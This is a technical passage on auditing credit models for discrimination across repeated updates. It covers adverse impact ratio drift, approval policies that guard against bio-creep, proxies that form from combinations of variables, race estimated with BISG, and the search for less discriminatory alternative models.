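Even a careful rule can miss a slow decline if the baseline changes with each update. When Relman Colfax compared alternative models for Upstart, it would not recommend one that pushed a group's AIR below 0.90 for the first time. For a group already below 0.90, it ruled out any statistically significant further fall. The firm designed these rules to choose a replacement for one baseline model. If a lender applied them to every update and compared each release with the last, they would block release 7 in the example. But they would allow a group that started at 0.88 to lose half a point every month, because no single loss would be statistically significant.

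Small lenders have less *statistical power*, meaning a lower chance of detecting a real change. With a tenth of the applicants (200 protected-group and 800 control-group a month), the fall from the starting month to release 12 is only about 1.1 standard errors, and the lender has roughly an 18% chance of flagging it. Pooling the first three months and the last three raises the fall to only 1.6 standard errors. The fixed limit also flags the problem later if the lender requires the gap to be statistically significant, as Relman Colfax did. The AIR still falls below 0.90 at release 7, but the expected gap between the groups does not exceed two standard errors until release 10. For an 80% chance of catching the full six-point fall, the lender would need about 1,400 protected-group applicants and 5,500 control-group applicants in each of the two months compared.

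### Scoring the same applicants twice

A lender can remove much of this noise by scoring one fixed file of past applications with both releases. The AIR depends on decisions and not on repayment, so the file can include applicants whom the lender rejected. Anyone who gets the same decision from both releases drops out of the comparison, and only those whose decision changes matter. If $b$ applicants lose approval and $c$ gain it, the net loss in standard errors is approximately

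$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

Suppose an update rejects 1.25% of protected applicants who were previously approved and approves 0.75% who were previously rejected, so their approval rate falls by half a percentage point. In a file of 2,000 protected applicants, 25 lose approval and 15 gain it, so the fall is $10/\sqrt{40}$, or about 1.6 standard errors. In a file of 10,000, it is $50/\sqrt{200}$, or about 3.5 standard errors. The same fall was 0.3 standard errors when the lender compared two different months of applicants.

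This helps small lenders most, because they can build the file up over time. A lender with 200 protected applicants a month has 2,000 after ten months. If it scores them with the reference release and release 12, then even if every update changed decisions for different people, 300 would lose approval and 180 would gain it. That is about 5.5 standard errors, compared with 1.1 from the separate months. (These figures cover only the protected group. The lender should score control applicants too, which adds a little noise.)

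A fixed file cannot show changes in who applies. If the lender starts advertising to people with short credit histories, and more of the new applicants from the protected group fall below the cutoff, the AIR among actual applicants drops while the AIR on the file stays the same. An old file also lacks any variable that the vendor began collecting later, so the lender may not be able to run the new release on it.

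The remedy is to keep the reference release and run it alongside the current release on each month's new applicants. Suppose the reference release had an AIR of 0.95 in the starting month and would have had 0.91 on this month's applicants, while the current release has 0.85. Of the total fall of 0.10, the change in applicants then accounts for 0.04 and the updates for 0.06.

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, tested a version of this design in simulations. In each of ten periods, they scored the same people with an updated model and with the unchanged original. They measured the gap between groups in the true-positive rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the model correctly flags. An audit reached a conclusion only if the 95% uncertainty interval for the change in the gap lay entirely above, below or within a half-point margin on either side of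 zero. In one setting with 1,250 people per period, 1,919 of 2,000 audits were inconclusive, 78 were right and 3 were wrong. Another common way of calculating the interval from the same data increased right conclusions to 376 and wrong ones to 43. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were that updating had reduced the gap by more than the margin.

The AIR should need fewer people than this because it uses every applicant, while a true-positive rate uses only those with the outcome. The study also ignored the direction of the gaps, which causes an error that a lender can avoid by recording which group is ahead. In one example, the original model treats two groups equally and the update opens a five-point gap. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the average estimate of the increase is only about three points. Chance makes the original model's zero gap look like two points in one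 direction or the other, and these differences can't cancel out when direction is ignored. Averaging over more periods therefore does not remove the error.

Ceross and Zhu also recommend reporting each group's own rates, because a gap can narrow while the disadvantaged group's outcomes get worse. In their example using census employment data, updating narrowed the average gap in false-positive rates by 0.69 points, yet the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. An AIR can likewise improve only because the lender approves fewer white applicants.

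### Bio-creep

Drug regulators face a similar problem when a company has to show only that its new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is slightly worse than the last, regulators can eventually approve one that is much worse than the first, which is the bio-creep mentioned earlier. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether repeated updates to diagnostic software could cause the same gradual decline.

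They judged each version by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version was acceptable if it was no more than five percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one. This five-point allowance is the *non-inferiority margin*. The manufacturer had to demonstrate acceptability in a statistical test, and the policies differed mainly in which earlier version it had to use for comparison:

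- *Reset* compares the new version with the last approved one.
- *Baseline* compares it with the first.
- *BAC* (bad approval count) requires it to be acceptable next to every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals, to 0.2 within a moving window of 15 rounds in these simulations.
- *BABR* (bad approval and benchmark ratios) works similarly, but permits more testing after a version has proved strictly better than the previous benchmark.

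In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Each update was acceptable by itself, but two consecutive updates made the software worse on both measures. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity at the end of each simulation.

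| Policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0.799 |

Under steady decline, Reset approved about nine updates and lost seven points of sensitivity and about as much specificity. Baseline prevented this but did worse in the other simulation, because once the software was far better than its first version, later versions could lose much of the improvement and still pass. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations but were slower to approve good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 0.753 under BAC, compared with 0.790 when the manufacturer could release everything immediately.

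### What carries over to lending

A lender that accepts any fall in AIR of up to 0.01 since the last release would accept every update in the twelve-month example, because each lowers the AIR by about 0.008. If the lender measured the fall from the starting month instead, release 2 would already exceed the same margin, although the lender would need precise data to detect this.

The weakness of Baseline also applies here. Suppose an early update raises the AIR from 0.90 to 0.97. If the lender keeps the original release as its reference, later updates can undo the whole gain without failing the comparison. The lender would do better to make the improved release the new reference, but only after showing that the improvement is real. The highest of twelve noisy measurements probably overstates the true AIR, so a lender that automatically adopted it as the reference would later see apparent declines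 even if the true AIR had not changed.

Feng and colleagues' policies also put the burden of proof on the party that wants to make the change, by rejecting an update unless the data show that it is not much worse. Lenders' usual tests pass a release unless the data show a significant problem, so a lender with little data passes easily. With the monthly samples in the example, measuring no change in the gap after a release would show only, at 95% confidence, that the gap had grown by less than about 2.9 points. A fixed file of 10,000 protected applicants is far more informative, since a measured fall of half a point in their approval rate would show that the true fall was less than about 0.75 points.

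The simulations are only indirect evidence about lending. They were about diagnostic accuracy rather than the gap between two groups, which can widen even while accuracy improves for both. They also assumed that the true diagnosis is eventually known for every patient, so they leave out the selective labels a lender faces when it monitors accuracy within each group.

The assumption that the patient population stays the same is the hardest to meet. When Feng and colleagues let the versions' relative quality change over time, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for the first version, left unchanged. They advise checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using the policy. The lending equivalent would be an update that looks fair on last year's applicants but unfair on this year's.

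Later work partly relaxes this assumption. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a method that learns from incoming data how readily to approve updates. The method can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If the population changes gradually, the average loss stays within a set margin of that penalty. The method still needs the true outcome for every case it monitors, and it controls prediction errors, not disparities.

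Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, audit disparity directly, measuring it as the difference between two groups' approval rates. Their auditor learns in advance which family of models the owner might switch to, then identifies the members with the same disparity as the audited model. An earlier method required updates to keep the same predictions on the audit sample, which left almost no room to change the model. Ajarra and Basu prove that their approach works for any finite family of models, though not for every infinite one. If a vendor could describe its planned updates precisely enough, a lender might clear some of them before release, but the lender would still have to watch for changes in who applies.

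Medical regulators already use fixed references. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's device regulator compares software retrained on new data with the last registered version. A statistically significant difference in performance requires a new submission, while the manufacturer handles smaller changes itself. The comparison therefore includes the combined effect of all small changes since the last registration, although a manufacturer that tests on little data is less likely to find a significant difference. According to The FDA Group's *Guidance Breakdown*, US guidance on planned changes to medical AI calls for manufacturers to assess the individual and cumulative effects of modifications and to compare modified versions with the original device.

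### More tests, more false alarms

A real lender tracks more than one protected group. Relman Colfax tested for five groups in Upstart's case: Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, women, and people aged 62 or older. With twelve releases a year, that makes 60 comparisons. If the lender flags every fall of more than two standard errors, it should expect one or two false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

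The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5%, the lender would need to raise its limit from two standard errors to about 3.1. Its chance of flagging a change when comparing release 12 with the starting month would then fall from 92% to about 61%. The correction is stricter than necessary because the comparisons all share the starting month's data. Lenders that update often would do better with a CUSUM, which adds up small deviations, or an anytime-valid test, which allows checking at any time.

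Reusing one fixed file carries a different risk, because modelers may gradually fit the model to the file. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who tested 50 changes to a model on the same 100 cases and kept making changes in whichever direction passed. Without a correction for repeated testing, the developer got at least one inferior model approved in 75% of the runs. By the end, the tests indicated that accuracy had improved by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

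Corrected tests kept the risk to the intended 10% when they told the developer only whether each change had passed. In a second simulation, where most changes were real improvements, the Bonferroni correction approved two changes on average, while methods that accounted for the similarity between versions approved five or more. Many lenders already separate modelers from fairness testers, which also makes the fixed file harder to game. A lender can add protection by occasionally replacing the file and scoring the new one with the reference release.

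### When the lender has to estimate race

The calculations so far assume that the lender knows each applicant's group. If it relies on BISG estimates instead, their errors can delay an alarm. Suppose 75% of the applicants counted as Black in the twelve-month example are Black and the rest are white, while 5% of those counted as white are Black. The measured AIR then starts at 0.96 instead of 0.95 and does not fall below 0.90 until release 12, five months late. The fall since the starting month is about 2.4 standard errors instead of 3.4.

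Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain this dilution in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. When an analyst uses estimated race in a regression, the result for each group mixes the true results for several groups, which tends to shrink the measured disparity. But they also linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums by ZIP code, and found that errors in the race estimates varied with neighborhood income and racial composition. Such errors can make a disparity look either larger or smaller. Relman Colfax did not test for disparities affecting Native American or multiracial applicants because the BISG estimates for those groups were too unreliable.

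A lender comparing releases should at least keep its method of estimating race constant. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found that disparity estimates are sensitive to the probability cutoff used to assign people to groups. If a lender changed the cutoff between releases, the AIR could shift without any change in lending.

Even then, the error can change with an update, as in the earlier example of white applicants in mostly Black neighborhoods, and it can completely hide a real loss. Suppose an update takes approval from 25 Black applicants and gives it to 25 white applicants who have the same BISG probabilities because they share surnames and live in the same areas. The measured AIR does not change, even on a fixed file. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that proxy information alone usually cannot determine the size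 of a disparity, however many applicants the lender has. To detect the swap, the lender would need better information about race for at least some applicants.

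## Can a review of input variables find proxies that form over time?

A review of input variables can find a single variable that stands in for a protected trait. It usually misses a proxy that forms when an update combines variables that each passed review, because reviewers judge variables one at a time and often only once.

### How lenders review variables

Reviewers first ask whether a variable has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness. They then measure how strongly it correlates with race, sex or another protected trait. Many lenders use the results to sort variables into lists. In the interviews by Black and colleagues, a green variable has a clear and defensible relationship to credit, a yellow one needs further analysis, and a red one is one that modelers must not use. Relman Colfax's second report on Upstart notes that some lenders skip the correlation check for some or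 all variables.

A list of approved variables saves time when a vendor updates its model every month, but a variable's correlation with race can change after the review. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) imagines a correlation that is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. If a Georgia lender began to draw most of its applicants from Atlanta, an approved variable could become a proxy without any change to the variable or the model.

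An overall correlation can also miss a variable that identifies a group only at certain values. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) tested this on synthetic data in which 20% of people belonged to a group. One variable had an overall correlation of only 0.02 with membership, but among the tenth of people with its most revealing values, 86% belonged to the group.

Sharma, who works at Upstart, proposes looking at the most revealing range of values instead. If a share $\pi$ of all applicants belong to the group, and a share $\kappa$ of those in that range do, the strength of the evidence is

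$$B = \frac{\kappa/(1-\kappa)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

This ratio, called a Bayes factor, measures how much the range raises the odds that someone belongs to the group. The lender flags any variable whose $B$ exceeds a set limit. A limit on $\kappa$ alone would be much too lenient for small groups, because 95% certainty requires a $B$ of 19 for a group that makes up half of all applicants, but about 614 for one that makes up 3%.

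### The monitor's two-part test

A close proxy must predict a protected trait, and its ability to predict default must come from its link to that trait. Relman Colfax therefore tested Upstart's variables in two steps. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) gives the results for sex and age.

In the first step, the firm trained models to predict each borrower's group from all of Upstart's input variables. It compared the models' F1 scores with those of random guessing based on the groups' shares of borrowers. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more group members and mislabels fewer other borrowers as members. The race results come from the second report.

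| Trait predicted | Random guessing | Regression | Random forest (many decision trees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age 62 or older | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

Relman Colfax judged the improvement over guessing to be substantial only for age. It then measured how well each variable alone predicted each trait, using Information Value with a limit of 0.3. No variable exceeded the limit for race or sex, but some did for age.

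In the second step, Relman Colfax tested whether those variables were useful only because they revealed age. The firm retrained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on borrowers aged 62 or older, each time with and without the flagged variables. Within either group, a variable cannot improve predictions by revealing whether a borrower is under 62. Removing the variables still had a small but statistically significant effect on the model's performance in at least one of the groups, so the firm concluded that the variables were not acting solely as proxies for age.

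This shows that the variables had some value beyond identifying people over 62, but it doesn't show that most of their value came from something else. The firm's definition also counts a variable as a close proxy if it is useful *largely* because of age. To rule that out, the firm would have to compare the loss of performance within each group with the loss in the full model. Even within the younger group, a variable could be useful because of age, for example by separating 25-year-olds from 55-year-olds.

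Lenders usually keep a variable from revealing age by capping it. For example, a lender might count every account open for ten years or more as exactly ten years old, so that the model can't use the longest histories to identify older applicants. Upstart already capped variables at a point where a set percentage of people were younger than 62, but Relman Colfax recommended a stricter cap for nontraditional variables that strongly predict age, such as the year of an applicant's most recent degree. A lender also has to recheck its caps as its applicants change, because a cap that hides age in one pool of applicants may not work in an older pool.

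The second step is harder to apply to race, which most lenders have to estimate. Suppose a variable predicts default only because it reveals race. Some applicants whom BISG labels as Black are white, and the variable would help to distinguish them from the Black applicants in that group. It would therefore still help predict default within the group and look more legitimate than it is.

Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* describes a similar test that the company runs on each variable. The test measures how well the variable predicts default or early repayment among all applicants, and then within a demographic group. In the paper's example, people named James and Mary repay less often than people named Michael and Jessica, but only because they are older on average, so the names don't predict repayment within an age group. Because the test doesn't depend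 on any particular model, it can find a proxy before a model learns to use it, but it misses combinations of variables that a model creates during training.

### Proxies that pass one at a time

In the earlier example of prepaid phone plans and credit unions, a reviewer who checked the phone data in March and the banking data in July would find zero correlation with race both times. Sharma's test would also pass each variable, with a Bayes factor of 1. But 90% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants have both or neither, so the combination has a Bayes factor of 9.

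Some real variables could combine in this way. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) describes a hypothetical bank model that uses a change of last name and the number of joint bank accounts, which together reveal divorce. Adding marital status to the model makes both variables useless, so they had predicted default only by standing in for it. A variable may also act as a proxy only in a certain context. In an example from *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025), none of the single women in the population apply for a car loan, so applying for one reveals an applicant's sex only if the applicant is single.

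Variables that are each weakly related to race can also predict it more strongly together. Suppose 20% of applicants are Black, and the lender rejects any variable with a Bayes factor above 3. Each month the vendor adds a yes-or-no variable that is true for 40% of Black applicants and 20% of everyone else. Within each group, the variables are unrelated to one another.

| Update | Bayes factor of the new variable | Bayes factor of all new variables together | Chance that an applicant with all of them is Black | Share of Black applicants with all of them |
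|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 33% | 40% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 67% | 6% |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 80% | 3% |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 89% | 1% |

Every new variable passes, but the combination exceeds the lender's limit from the second update on. Unlike the proxy in the phone example, this one can work in a simple scorecard because each variable points in the same direction. Few applicants have all five, so the adverse impact ratio (AIR) might barely change even if the model rejected every one of them.

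Relman Colfax acknowledged that its method could not show whether any combination of variables created inside Upstart's model predicted a protected trait, so it could not rule out proxies. The firm suggested that Upstart keep weighing this risk, and the feasibility of a more interpretable model, against the benefits of the existing one.

The first step of its test offers some reassurance, because a random forest can use combinations of variables. If all the inputs together barely predict race, a strong proxy for race among most borrowers is unlikely. But the forest did slightly worse than the regression for every trait, so it may not have been good at finding combinations. A proxy that affects only 1% of borrowers might also barely change an average score, and the race labels were BISG estimates.

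### What counts as a proxy, and who can measure it

Researchers define proxies in several ways, which require different kinds of access. Tschantz compares many of these definitions, including the influential ones in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) and *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017).

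| Definition | What makes something a proxy | What a tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | It predicts the protected trait | Applicants' data and groups, but not the model |
| Capacity and influence | It predicts the trait, and changing it changes the model's output | The above, plus the ability to run the model on altered applications |
| Prince and Schwarcz | It is useful at least partly because it predicts the trait | Applicants' data, groups and repayment records |
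| Datta and colleagues | A calculation inside the model both predicts the trait and affects the output | The model's internal structure |

A tester can measure the first three from outside the model. Capacity alone is too broad a criterion, since almost every variable has some correlation with race. Adding influence often doesn't narrow it much, because many machine learning methods make at least slight use of every available variable.

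Prince and Schwarcz give the example of a life insurer that charges more to members of a Facebook group promoting genetic testing for cancer risk among African Americans. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry certain genes, and it would stop predicting claims in a model that already included genetic risk. Membership is therefore a proxy for genes. It is probably not a proxy for race, even though most of the people harmed are Black, because it would still predict claims among people of the same race.

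A lender could apply this test by adding race to a research copy of its model and checking whether a variable loses weight. The result can mislead when variables overlap. Tschantz shows that ridge regression, a common method, splits the weight evenly between two equally informative variables, so each looks like a proxy for the other. The test also needs repayment records, which a lender has only for approved applicants. Prince and Schwarcz count a variable that is useful even partly through its link to the trait, so some of Upstart's age variables might fail their test despite having passed Relman Colfax's.

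Datta and colleagues look inside the model because outside tests can miss a disguised proxy. In their example, a bank favors white ZIP codes but also offers loans to people with little interest in borrowing, who are unlikely to accept. Approval rates by race come out equal, yet one step of the calculation still sorts applicants by race. Their method breaks the model into such steps. For each result $X$ and protected trait $Z$, it measures

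$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The method also measures how often the decision changes when the applicant's result for that step is replaced with another person's. A step that exceeds set limits on both measures is a proxy use, and a person then decides whether it is acceptable.

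Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of proxy use based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once. Their method looks inside the model instead, but it examines one expression at a time, so it can miss a proxy spread over many steps that each have little influence. A bias that builds up through small updates could easily take that form. A lender that buys its model may also have no access to the internal structure.

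### Checks for a series of releases

A lender can check a new release from outside the model by comparing its scores across racial groups among applicants of equal risk. The reference release's score can serve as the measure of risk, so the check doesn't need repayment records. Suppose 400 Black and 1,600 white applicants all scored about 690 under the reference release. Under the new one, the Black applicants average 685 and the white applicants 690, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. The gap is about 4.5 standard errors, so the updates have almost certainly added something that correlates with race.

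If a new release gives Black borrowers lower scores than the reference release did, the cause could be a proxy or a better measure of risk. Repayment records can later help tell which. If Black borrowers default less often than white borrowers with the same new score, the new release probably lowered their scores too far. Comparing the two releases can't find a proxy that was already in the reference release.

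The lender can also attribute a change in disparity to individual variables. The usual tool is the Shapley value, which is a variable's average effect on a score over every order in which the variables could be added to the calculation. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the gap between groups into a contribution from each variable.

Using the Shapley method to divide the score gap between groups among the input variables can reveal some proxies that a variable review misses. Suppose a model's July release deducts 40 points from applicants who have both a certain phone plan and a credit union account, or neither. In a pool with equal numbers of Black and white applicants, Black applicants lose 36 points on average and white applicants lose 4, a gap of 32. The Shapley method assigns 16 points of the gap to each variable, even though neither is correlated with race on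 its own, whereas in March the phone data contributed nothing to the gap.

Attribution can also reveal changes that offset each other. If each of twelve updates lowers Black applicants' relative scores by half a point through one variable and raises them by half a point through another, the total gap stays the same. But comparing the latest release with the reference release on a fixed file would show that each variable's contribution had changed by six points.

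Attribution cannot replace measuring outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that outcomes can be equal across groups even when a variable's contributions are related to group membership, and unequal even when no single variable's contributions are. Ferrara describes a tool that tests the contributions together and then identifies the variables behind any difference. Unequal contributions don't prove that a variable is a proxy. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) found that age's contribution to predicted default differed sharply between women and men in models that met every formal fairness condition it checked, though this difference could reflect real differences in risk.

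Reviewing only what changed since the last release takes the least work, but in the phone example it would miss the proxy if the reviewer looked at the banking data alone. The reviewer should instead train a model to predict race from all the inputs, once with the old set and once with the new one. In July, accuracy would rise from 50% with the old set to 90% with the new one. To catch proxies that form more slowly, the lender should compare each release's inputs with those of the reference release.

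Fagan proposes a similar measure, a model's *total proxy power*. A lender would have to choose the model with less of it when two models are equally accurate, and lawmakers could eventually set a cap. A fixed cap on the total could stop the build-up in the five-variable example, but a limit on each variable would not.

### When a proxy is also a good predictor

The main objection to banning proxies is that a variable can reveal a protected trait and still be a legitimate predictor. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for sickle cell anemia. The gene is more common among Black people, but the test detects the cause of the disease, so calling it a proxy for race would be odd. Traditional credit scores also correlate with race, and lenders generally accept them.

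Many variables act partly as proxies. Suppose a variable improves default predictions by 10 units among all applicants, but by only 4 within each racial group. About 60% of its predictive value then comes from its link with race. Neither agencies nor courts have said whether 60% counts as "largely", and the percentage may change with each new pool of applicants.

Removing such a variable may not solve the problem. Prince and Schwarcz argue that if a trait predicts the outcome in ways the other data don't capture, a model without the obvious proxies will rely on less obvious ones. Better data on the causes of the outcome can help. If Black applicants default more often because they have lower savings, adding savings data would make neighborhood less useful as a stand-in for race. An update can weaken an old proxy as well as create a new one, so a lender has to retest old variables too.

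Sharma proposes adjusting a proxy instead of removing it, by adding a correction calculated from the applicant's other variables. In a test on 2018 California census data, people categorized as "some other race" made up about 12% of the sample but 29% of those without a high school diploma. Removing education from a model that predicted income lowered its accuracy score from 0.896 to 0.887. At settings that clearly weakened the proxy, one version of the adjustment kept 51% to 89% of the accuracy that removal would have lost.

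But the model still receives the variables used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original variable. The adjusted variable would pass a review on its own, even though combining it with those other variables would still reveal everything the original did.

Tschantz doubts that any precise ban on proxies could work, because it would either cover too little or forbid almost all prediction. A lender can still decide which proxies to investigate first. Relman Colfax planned to focus on flagged variables that also drove disparities, and to check whether less discriminatory alternatives excluded them.

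## Can the search for less discriminatory alternatives keep up with updates?

A lender can search for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA) at every update, and the search may take very little computing, but it compares only the candidates for that release. If the lender never compares them with earlier releases too, it can find a better alternative every month while the disparity in its lending keeps growing.

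### The procedure

A search has five steps:

1. Choose a performance measure and decide how much of it to give up. This allowance is the *tolerance*.
2. Generate candidate models.
3. Measure each candidate's performance and disparity on data that played no part in its training.
4. Among the candidates within the tolerance, choose the one with the smallest disparity.
5. Test the choice again on later applicants.

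Lenders handle even the first step differently. Some teams interviewed by Black and colleagues measured performance by accuracy, and others by forecast losses in dollars. Many used the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repays above a randomly chosen borrower who defaults. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a lender has five candidate models and sets each one's cutoff to approve the same number of applicants, so that none looks fairer just because it approves more people. The last column shows each model's adverse impact ratio (AIR) among the next quarter's applicants, which the lender does not know when it chooses a model.

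| Candidate | AUC | AIR | AIR next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: most accurate | 0.750 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| B: A without one variable | 0.745 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| C: different settings | 0.748 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| D: different settings | 0.744 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| E: trained with a fairness penalty | 0.738 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

With no tolerance, the lender has to keep A. A tolerance of 0.5% leads to C, 1% to D and 2% to E. If the lender picks D, its advantage over A shrinks from 0.08 to 0.03 within a quarter, and C turns out to have been both fairer and more accurate than D.

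### Generating candidates

The oldest method is to change the list of variables. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that adding or dropping variables was the only option for traditional statistical models. A bank might, for instance, replace one type of credit score with another that produces a smaller disparity. *Drop-one* analysis removes one variable at a time and retrains the model. It needs few retrainings (50 for a model with 50 variables), but it works badly when several variables carry the same information. In the earlier example of five variables that together reveal race, removing any one of them still leaves a combination with a Bayes factor of 16.

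A wider search varies many choices at once. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) compares model building to a tree in which each choice, such as which variables to use or how many times to go through the training data, leads to a different branch. Developers usually follow only a few branches. An LDA search follows more and measures both accuracy and disparity at the end of each. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes comparing different families of models as well as tuning one family, and uses mortgage lending as its case study.

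Other methods reduce the disparity during training. Ordinary training minimizes prediction error, while training with a fairness penalty minimizes

$$\text{error} + w \times \text{disparity}$$

where a larger weight $w$ produces a smaller disparity, usually at some cost in accuracy. Adversarial training uses a second model that tries to guess applicants' race from their scores, and adjusts the credit model to make guessing harder. One engineer told Black and colleagues that an adversarial method had far more effect than drop-one analysis.

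Monthly updates affect these methods differently. A dropped variable stays out, but a later update can add others that carry the same information. A fairness penalty applies again at the next retraining, although the same weight may produce a different disparity on new data. If the lender picked a model from thousands of candidates, it can reuse that model's settings, but retraining with them produces a new model, so the lender has to measure disparity again.

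### How far a search can go

Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with a smaller impact almost always exists. Credit models make many mistakes, and a different model can distribute them differently between groups. The more accurate the original model, the fewer mistakes there are to redistribute.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculate where that room runs out. They define a model's usefulness to the lender as $U = \text{TPR} - \lambda\,\text{FPR}$. Here TPR is the share of creditworthy applicants it approves, FPR is the share of would-be defaulters it approves, and $\lambda$ is the relative cost of approving defaulters. A decision rule that is at least as useful and has equal approval rates exists if and only if $U$ is no higher than

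$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](BR_1 - BR_2)$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and $BR_1$ and $BR_2$ are the groups' repayment rates, with the first group's higher.

If $\lambda$ is 1 and two groups of 1,000 people have repayment rates of 90% and 80%, a perfect model would approve 900 people from the first group and 800 from the second. Rejecting 100 creditworthy people from the first group would equalize the approval rates and lower $U$ by 100/1,700, so $U^*$ is about 0.94. Real models score far lower. When $\lambda = 1$, a model's highest $U$ across all cutoffs is its KS statistic, a common performance measure, for which one vendor in the interviews gave 0.5 as an example.

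A lender therefore can't argue that a fairer and equally useful decision rule is mathematically impossible. But the rule in the proof is built from applicants' future repayment outcomes, which no real model has, so the proof doesn't show that the lender could build such a rule.

Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding whether a better alternative exists is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. This is a weak excuse for not searching, because a lender that fully knew its applicant population could efficiently get as close as it liked to the least discriminatory model. The difficulty also matters little if the law requires only alternatives that are clearly better.

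Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, turn the search into an optimization problem for linear models:

$$\min_f\ \Delta(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FNR}(f) \le \text{FNR}_0 + \varepsilon_1, \quad \text{FPR}(f) \le \text{FPR}_0 + \varepsilon_2$$

$\Delta$ is the disparity, FNR is the share of creditworthy applicants the model rejects, the subscript 0 marks the original model, and each $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. Limiting the two error rates separately protects the lender better than limiting total error, because a bad loan usually costs more than rejecting a good applicant. The method can also prove that no linear model does better on the given data, which a random search can't do. But to calculate FNR, a lender must know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

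Gillis and colleagues ran 18 searches on three public datasets and found a less discriminatory alternative every time. In 14 cases, they proved it was the best linear model. In one case, the gap in wrongful rejections between applicants with thin credit files and everyone else fell from 13.9 percentage points to 3.3. They then simulated worse repayment by removing 10% of the applicants who repaid. The original model's gap was still 13.9 points, but the best alternative reduced it only to 9.5. A search result can therefore become outdated even if the lender does not update its model.

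### When to stop searching

A lender that trains random candidates never knows whether the next one would have been better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* gives a rule for stopping. With a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, the chance that one more candidate beats the best of the first $t$ is never more than

$$1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\alpha} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

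at any point in the search after the first candidate. With $\alpha$ at 5%, this limit is 7.3% after 101 candidates and about 1% after 1,001. A new candidate can at most eliminate the remaining gap. If the best one so far has a 5-point gap in approval rates, one more candidate will on average reduce it by no more than 0.37 points after 101 candidates, or 0.05 points after 1,001.

The guarantee covers one dataset and one training procedure, so a lender that retrains every month needs a new guarantee each time. To keep all twelve guarantees in a year valid with 95% confidence, the lender can divide $\alpha$ by twelve, which raises the limit after 1,001 candidates only from about 1.0% to 1.2%.

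In the paper's tests on lending, income and employment data, disparity often varied by about 20 points between candidate models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than 5. After about 60 candidates, each additional one improved results by only hundredths of a percent. Training a candidate cost about $0.00004. Lenders use far more than the 3,000 records in these tests, but even if each candidate cost a thousand times as much, training 1,000 of them would cost about $40. The larger expense is probably the staff time to check and approve the chosen model.

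### Whether the advantage lasts

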